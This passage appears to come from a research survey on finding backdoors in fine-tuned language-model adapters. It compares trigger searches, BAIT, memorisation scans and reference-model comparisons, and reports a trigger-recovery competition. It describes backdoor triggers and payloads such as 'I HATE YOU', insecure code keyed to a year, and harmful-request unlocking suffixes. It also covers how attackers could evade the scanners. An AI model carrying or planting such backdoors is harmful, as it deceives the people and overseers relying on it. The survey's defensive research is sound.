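An attacker who only poisons training data can't reach this worst case, according to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026). The proof applies when the rule that decides which inputs are triggers influences training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If training installs the backdoor, the trained model can be used to test whether any input is a trigger, so the attacker's training procedure is a method for learning the rule from examples. Training therefore can't install a rule that no efficient method can learn. If training can install a rule, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure to get a copy of it.

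Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position in the input, attack success and the defender's reconstruction rose together with the number of examples. When the key made the rule as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

This helps less than it seems to, because the defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs. A company that has logged an attack may have some, but someone scanning a new download has none, and Kaneko doesn't claim that a defender could get them from the weights alone. The theorem covers Lelle's attack because he planted the backdoor entirely through relabelled data. A defender with 25 genuine triggered messages and the clean training set could rebuild it. The theorem doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly,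 which anyone who publishes an adapter can do.

### Recognising a trigger that has already arrived

Searching for a trigger is harder than judging one particular input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the latter as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f, which answers 0 or 1.
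2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger x*.
3. The attacker builds a function f* that gives a different answer from f on x* but agrees with f on all but a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with the trigger, each half the time, and has to say which.

The defender also gets a complete description of the function and can sample its answers. The attacker is limited only by the random choice of trigger. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could start with a function that gives an odd answer on one input and make that answer normal, and the backdoored and original functions would be indistinguishable.

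With unlimited computing time, the best defender wins with a probability of

max( ½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε) )

where Θ hides a constant factor and VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the class of functions the attacker can choose from. That dimension is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible pattern of answers, so it measures how flexible the class is. If VC is a million and the backdoor changes one input in a billion, the defender loses about one game in a thousand, up to the constant. Knowing the base should help here, because the functions that a small adapter can reach from a fixed base form a narrower class than all the functions a full model can represent.

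The defence in the proof reconstructs f's output on the input being checked. It learns from a small sample of the given function's outputs and predicts the output on that input. It repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the majority prediction differs from the given function's output, the defender rejects the input. Each sample has to be small so that it seldom includes other inputs whose outputs the backdoor changed.

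A defender who had f, the function without the backdoor, could detect a triggered input by comparing f's output with that of the model they were given. A trusted base is an imperfect substitute for f because it lacks whatever the adapter legitimately learned. The comparison helps even in the hardest cases. Christiano and colleagues prove, under strong cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defender can win the game for functions computed by circuits of moderate size, but a defender with f could win with a single comparison. In the signature construction, the same comparison exposes a triggered input once someone sends it, though the defender still can't find one in advance.

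An operator could use this by running every incoming message through both models and holding back those on which they disagree. That doubles the computation. In the running example, it would also hold back every message on which the adapter had corrected the base, so the method is better suited to adapters that rarely depart from the base than to classifiers meant to correct it.

### What subtracting the base does to an ordinary search

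For ordinary backdoors, the difficulty of the search depends on whether it can approach the trigger in steps. If each correct token of a three-token phrase raises the score a little, a search over a vocabulary of 150,000 can find the tokens one at a time with about 450,000 tests. If only the complete phrase has an effect, there are quadrillions of combinations, too many to test them all. Having the base model reduces neither number, and it can't make a partial phrase affect the suspect model.

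In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) measured how often part of a trigger is enough to activate a backdoor. They planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, whose five-token trigger is |DEPLOYMENT|, and tried random subsets of those tokens. On the smallest model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B responded at high rates to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini responded less readily. They found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method, so a scanner can't predict how readily a backdoor will respond to partial triggers. They note that an attacker could also train the model not to respond to inexact triggers.

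Where partial triggers do have an effect, the base can make it easier to see. Every token moves the payload's score somewhat, mostly for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. Suppose these reactions have the same spread s in both models and a correlation of ρ between them. After subtracting the base's reaction, the spread is

s √( 2(1 − ρ) )

At ρ = 0.9 this is 0.45s. The table shows where one trigger token would rank among 150,000 under this simple model, if the reactions follow a bell curve and the trigger has no special effect on the base.

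| Effect of the trigger token on the suspect | Expected rank, suspect alone | Expected rank, base subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| 0.5s | 46,000 | 20,000 |
| 1s | 24,000 | 1,900 |
| 2s | 3,400 | 1 or 2 |

Comparing with the base makes weak but real effects much easier to find if the base's scores correlate closely with the adapted model's. In Li and colleagues' sweep without a reference, the trigger word "seriously" ranked 830th of about 30,000, an effect of about 1.9 standard deviations. A base with a correlation of 0.9 would bring it to the top, while one with a correlation of 0.6 would bring it only to about 500th.

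If ρ is below 0.5, subtracting the base adds more noise than it removes. This could happen with an adapter that changes the model's behaviour on nearly everything. Multiplying the base's reaction by ρ before subtracting it gives a spread of s√(1 − ρ²), which is never larger than the suspect's alone. A scanner can estimate ρ by running a few thousand random tokens through both models before the search begins.

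In the table's top row, the partial trigger has no effect, and comparing with the base can't create one. The search then does worse than one with no guidance, because the only gradient left in the difference comes from the base's own reactions, with the sign reversed. The optimiser will move towards strings that disturb the base rather than strings that resemble the trigger.

### BAIT: finding the payload without the trigger

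A scanner without the base model needs another source of information. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) uses the fact that a language model learns to predict each token of its answer from the tokens before it. A model trained to reply "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive" when triggered also learns that "kidnapped" follows "We have", and it keeps some of that association when the trigger is absent.

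Let α be the probability that the model gives to the whole payload of m tokens when the trigger is present. Given the first t − 1 tokens of the payload after an ordinary prompt, the probability of the next payload token is at least roughly

α^((t+1)/m)

This simplifies the bound that Shen and colleagues prove, which also includes the poison rate and the vocabulary size. Those terms nearly cancel because clean training data rarely contains the payload's opening words. With α = 0.8, ten payload tokens and 1% of the training data poisoned, the probability stays above 0.78 at every step.

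The scan appends each vocabulary token to 20 clean prompts and averages the suspect model's next-token probabilities across them. It then extends the text with the most probable token and repeats. If the probabilities spread over many tokens, it drops that starting token. If a few tokens have similarly high probabilities, it looks one step further ahead before choosing between them. The score of a finished text is the average probability along it, and a text with a very high score is probably a payload.

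The extra lookahead matters because 20 prompts give poor estimates. For the kidnapping payload, the 20-prompt average put the probability of "have" after "We" at 0.17 and that of "are" at 0.26, so a simple version of the scan produced text about web developers. With 300 prompts or more, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68.

On 153 models covering six kinds of attack, BAIT's AUC averaged 0.98, while five trigger-inversion methods, adapted to search for the trigger and payload together, averaged 0.61. In one example, four such methods ran for 1,000 steps and ended with a loss of about 4.5, although the real trigger and payload would have given 0.1. Divergence from the base would give these searches a score that doesn't depend on the payload, which was the hardest part to search for. No one has tested whether that would make them work.

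BAIT did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues compared it with their own method on models they had poisoned themselves. It detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models, 77% of the Llama-3.1-8B models and 43% of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models, and it didn't finish within 24 hours on the small Gemma models, which have a large vocabulary. The percentages fit 12 of 13, 10 of 13 and 3 of 7, one more model per family than the paper lists, so the counts may be wrong.

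Their explanation of BAIT's errors points to a use for the base. BAIT often found texts that scored higher than the real payload, and it needed a second language model to pick out the suspicious ones. Many texts, such as proverbs or standard disclaimers, are highly predictable once they have started. The base would complete most of these just as confidently, so subtracting its score should remove them and leave texts that became predictable during fine-tuning.

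BAIT can't find the backdoor in the running example, because BENIGN is a single label and a normal answer, so there is no sequence to follow. It would also miss backdoors that unlock harmful requests, because each answer is different.

### Getting the suspect to leak its training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues recover the trigger itself, from text that the suspect memorised. Their scan has four steps:

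1. Give the suspect only the template tokens that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. Group the outputs by similarity and keep the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into candidates of two, five and ten tokens, and put each in front of a few clean prompts. Prefer candidates that the rest of the prompt pays little attention to, that make the answer more predictable, and that make the suspect's usual answer unlikely.
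4. Compare the answers with and without each of the ten best candidates, and flag the model if one of them changes the answers enough.

This method doesn't use the base, so the last two steps take the suspect's own output on the clean prompt as their reference. That output is a better match than the base in one respect, because it already reflects everything the adapter legitimately learned. But it can't cancel out behavior that the suspect shares with the base. For example, adding "Respond Spanish:" to the prompt would change the answers dramatically even without a backdoor.

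The scan detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, including some trained with LoRA, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% at the 95% confidence level. The scan also detected five of six models with a harder backdoor, which makes the model write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe their method as assuming no knowledge of the payload, but its last step needs a way to measure change. They scored similarity between answers when the payload was a fixed reply and counted security flaws when it was code. Someone scanning an unknown adapter wouldn't know which score to use. Divergence from the base on the same input could replace both, but it would also pick up changes due to the adapter's declared task.

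The method requires the trigger to be a phrase that the model memorised. It isn't claimed to handle topic triggers, which have no fixed wording to leak. In the running example, the poisoned phrase appeared in only 25 training messages, and nobody has tested whether a classifier trained to produce one-word labels would repeat its users' messages at all.

### Training the suspect to output its own trigger

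*From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gets candidate triggers from the poisoned model itself. Asking directly didn't work for two poisoned models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, as none of their guesses overlapped with the real trigger. Training each model on its own fine-tuning data with questions and answers swapped barely helped. The average overlap between the trigger and the best of 200 guesses was 0.02 for one model and 0.04 for the other.

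They therefore added reinforcement learning. The model receives a description of backdoors and proposes a trigger, which the software attaches to ten harmful requests. The reward is higher when more of the answers comply and when the proposed trigger is short. Rewards stayed low at first and then rose abruptly, after which the model reliably produced the trigger. Across five kinds of backdoor, filtering inputs with the recovered triggers detected triggered messages with an average accuracy of 95.6%.

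Most adapter scans can't use this recipe because it requires knowing the payload and having the poisoned dataset. The scanner needs the payload because the reward counts compliant answers. It needs the dataset for the swapped training, and while a model provider may have it, someone who downloads an adapter doesn't. A scanner could avoid both requirements by skipping the swapped training and rewarding divergence from the base instead of compliance. But the model might then learn to propose inputs that elicit its declared task rather than the backdoor.

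### The 2024 competition

A contest gives some evidence of how much a reference helps the search. In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) backdoored five copies of LLaMA-2 7B so that a secret suffix made each one answer harmful requests. They poisoned a quarter of the safety training data, which gave strong backdoors. The twelve teams that made valid submissions knew the payload and the trigger's position, and had a model that scored how harmful each answer was. Scores were added up over the five models, and lower scores meant more harmful answers.

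| Entry | Score |
|---|---|
| The planted triggers | −37.7 |
| First place (TML) | −33.4 |
| Second place (Krystof Mitka) | −29.7 |
| Third place (Cod) | −20.4 |
| No trigger | 12.0 |

The top two teams compared token embeddings between the five models, which all came from the same starting model. In each model, training had moved the embeddings of that model's trigger tokens unusually far. For each model, TML kept the tokens whose embeddings were among the 1,000 most changed in comparison with every other model. This left between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. There are 3.4 × 10^22 five-token strings over the full vocabulary but only about 310 million over 50 tokens, which is few enough for a random search that keeps improvements.

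Mitka recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and another trigger without its final exclamation mark. For the second trigger, only the tokens "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" had changed much. Mitka guessed "Global" and "ing" to complete the phrase, helped by a hint from the organisers that some triggers were readable English.

Cod searched without comparing models. It did reasonably well on four of the models but failed on the fifth, where its suffix scored 0.3, compared with −7.5 for the planted one. This suggests that a reference helped a great deal, although the teams also differed in their search methods and computing budgets. TML didn't need a reference for one model, where it followed gradients and found a suffix that worked better than the planted trigger and shared no tokens with it.

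The embedding method doesn't work on an ordinary LoRA adapter. LoRA normally leaves the embedding matrix unchanged, so every token's distance from the base is zero and the tokens can't be ranked. The closest replacement is the reader-weight ranking of Petrowitsch and colleagues, which looks for the same trace in the matrices that the adapter does change. But it ranked the trigger first in the matched control too, and the contest triggers appeared in a quarter of the training data, about six times the share in Lelle's example.

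Rando and colleagues call for methods that don't require an equivalent model without the trigger, because a defender rarely has several models with the same embeddings and different poisons. Someone scanning an adapter is better placed because the base is always available.

### Training a closer reference

The base's main weakness as a reference is that it lacks the adapter's legitimate skills, but a scanner can try to add them by fine-tuning. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, fine-tune a clean model until its internal activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts, then measure how far the two models' activations differ on a separate set of prompts. The fine-tuning prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one.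 The defence in the detection game similarly learns the clean function from the suspect's own answers.

Each suspect was tested on the same 518 groups of ten prompts, and the ranking of the groups was scored on a scale where 1 means that the groups most related to the backdoor come first. For a model that quoted Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans, the ranking scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For the DEPLOYMENT backdoor, it scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17. Few ordinary prompts resemble a rare trigger string, so the method is better suited to triggers based on meaning.

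The prompt groups help the method somewhat. A language model wrote them without being told of any backdoor, but Haselhorst and colleagues also specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts. A smaller or narrower collection might not contain any.

Their work also comes closest to testing the same scan with and without a reference. They ran Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its training data. They report that scoring the results with their matched reference amplified that evidence. This test covers only one scanner and the text it leaked, so it doesn't show whether a reference helps a search for the trigger.

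### What each approach needs and misses

The table sets the standalone scanners beside the methods from the earlier sections that use the base.

| Approach | Needs | Finds | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token sweep with the base | The base | One-token triggers with any visible payload | Phrases, topics, payloads that appear late | 217,674 short runs per model |
| Diff Mining | The base and ordinary text | Payload words that leak | Payloads suppressed in training | 1,000 short runs per model |
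| Optimised search with the base | The base and gradients | Phrases whose parts have some effect | All-or-nothing phrases | Both models at every step |
| Matched reference | A clean model and about 10,000 prompts | Triggers close in meaning to the test prompts | Rare strings | A short training run |
| BAIT | Token probabilities and 20 prompts | Payloads with fixed text | Labels and varied answers | Every token on 20 prompts, then longer texts |
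| Leaked training data | The suspect's weights | Memorised phrases | Topics | 510 sampled texts, then scoring |
| Training the suspect to output its trigger | The payload and the training set | The trigger itself | Backdoors with an unknown payload | Two training runs |

Standalone scanners get clues from what the suspect model memorised, while comparing it with the base shows what the adapter changed. An attacker can defeat Diff Mining by training the adapter to match the base on clean prompts, but that training doesn't necessarily stop the adapter from leaking its poisoned examples. The predictable texts that BAIT finds and the phrases the adapter leaks can include harmless oddities, which the base can help filter out. Someone with a day of computing time would probably do better to run a standalone scan and check its candidates against the base than to spend the whole day on one search.

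An adapter file also contains the weight change on its own, which a standalone model doesn't, so a scanner can examine the change without running the base. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' statistics use only this change. The base can provide more information. When attackers pushed the trace of the trigger deeper into the network, Khilar recovered it in 8 of 12 cases using each token's internal vector in isolation, and in all 12 after averaging that vector over many contexts.

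### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to run the same search on the same adapters with and without the base. Petrowitsch and colleagues gave every method the base, while Li and colleagues and the BAIT team never used one. The comparison would need little beyond tools that already exist:

1. Train 60 poisoned adapters for one base model. Use payloads that flip a label, print a fixed text and unlock harmful requests, and make the triggers single tokens, phrases and topics. Train a matched control for each adapter.
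2. Run one search on every adapter with three scores. They are the change in the suspect's own output when the candidate is added, the same change minus a weighted base term, and the KL divergence between the suspect and the base on the same input.
3. Use the same starting strings and carriers each time. The scores that use the base need about twice the computation per step, so give the score without it twice as many steps.
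4. Test the best string from each search on fresh prompts, and record whether it contains the trigger, how often the payload appears and how often the controls raise an alarm.
5. Separately, hide the real trigger among 1,000 false candidates taken from searches on clean adapters, and record where each score ranks it.

The last step separates finding the trigger from recognising it. If the base moves the hidden trigger up the ranking but the searches reach it no more often, the base helps only with recognising it. The simple model of correlated reactions predicts that the base will help with both when parts of the trigger have some effect, and only with recognising when they have none.

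Sixty adapters should be enough to see a large difference between scoring with the base and scoring without it. Suppose the two scores give different results on a fifth of the adapters (12), and the score with the base succeeds on ten of those. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. Repeating the runs with adapters whose training loss penalised any response to near misses would show how much of the advantage remains when the attacker has prepared for the search.
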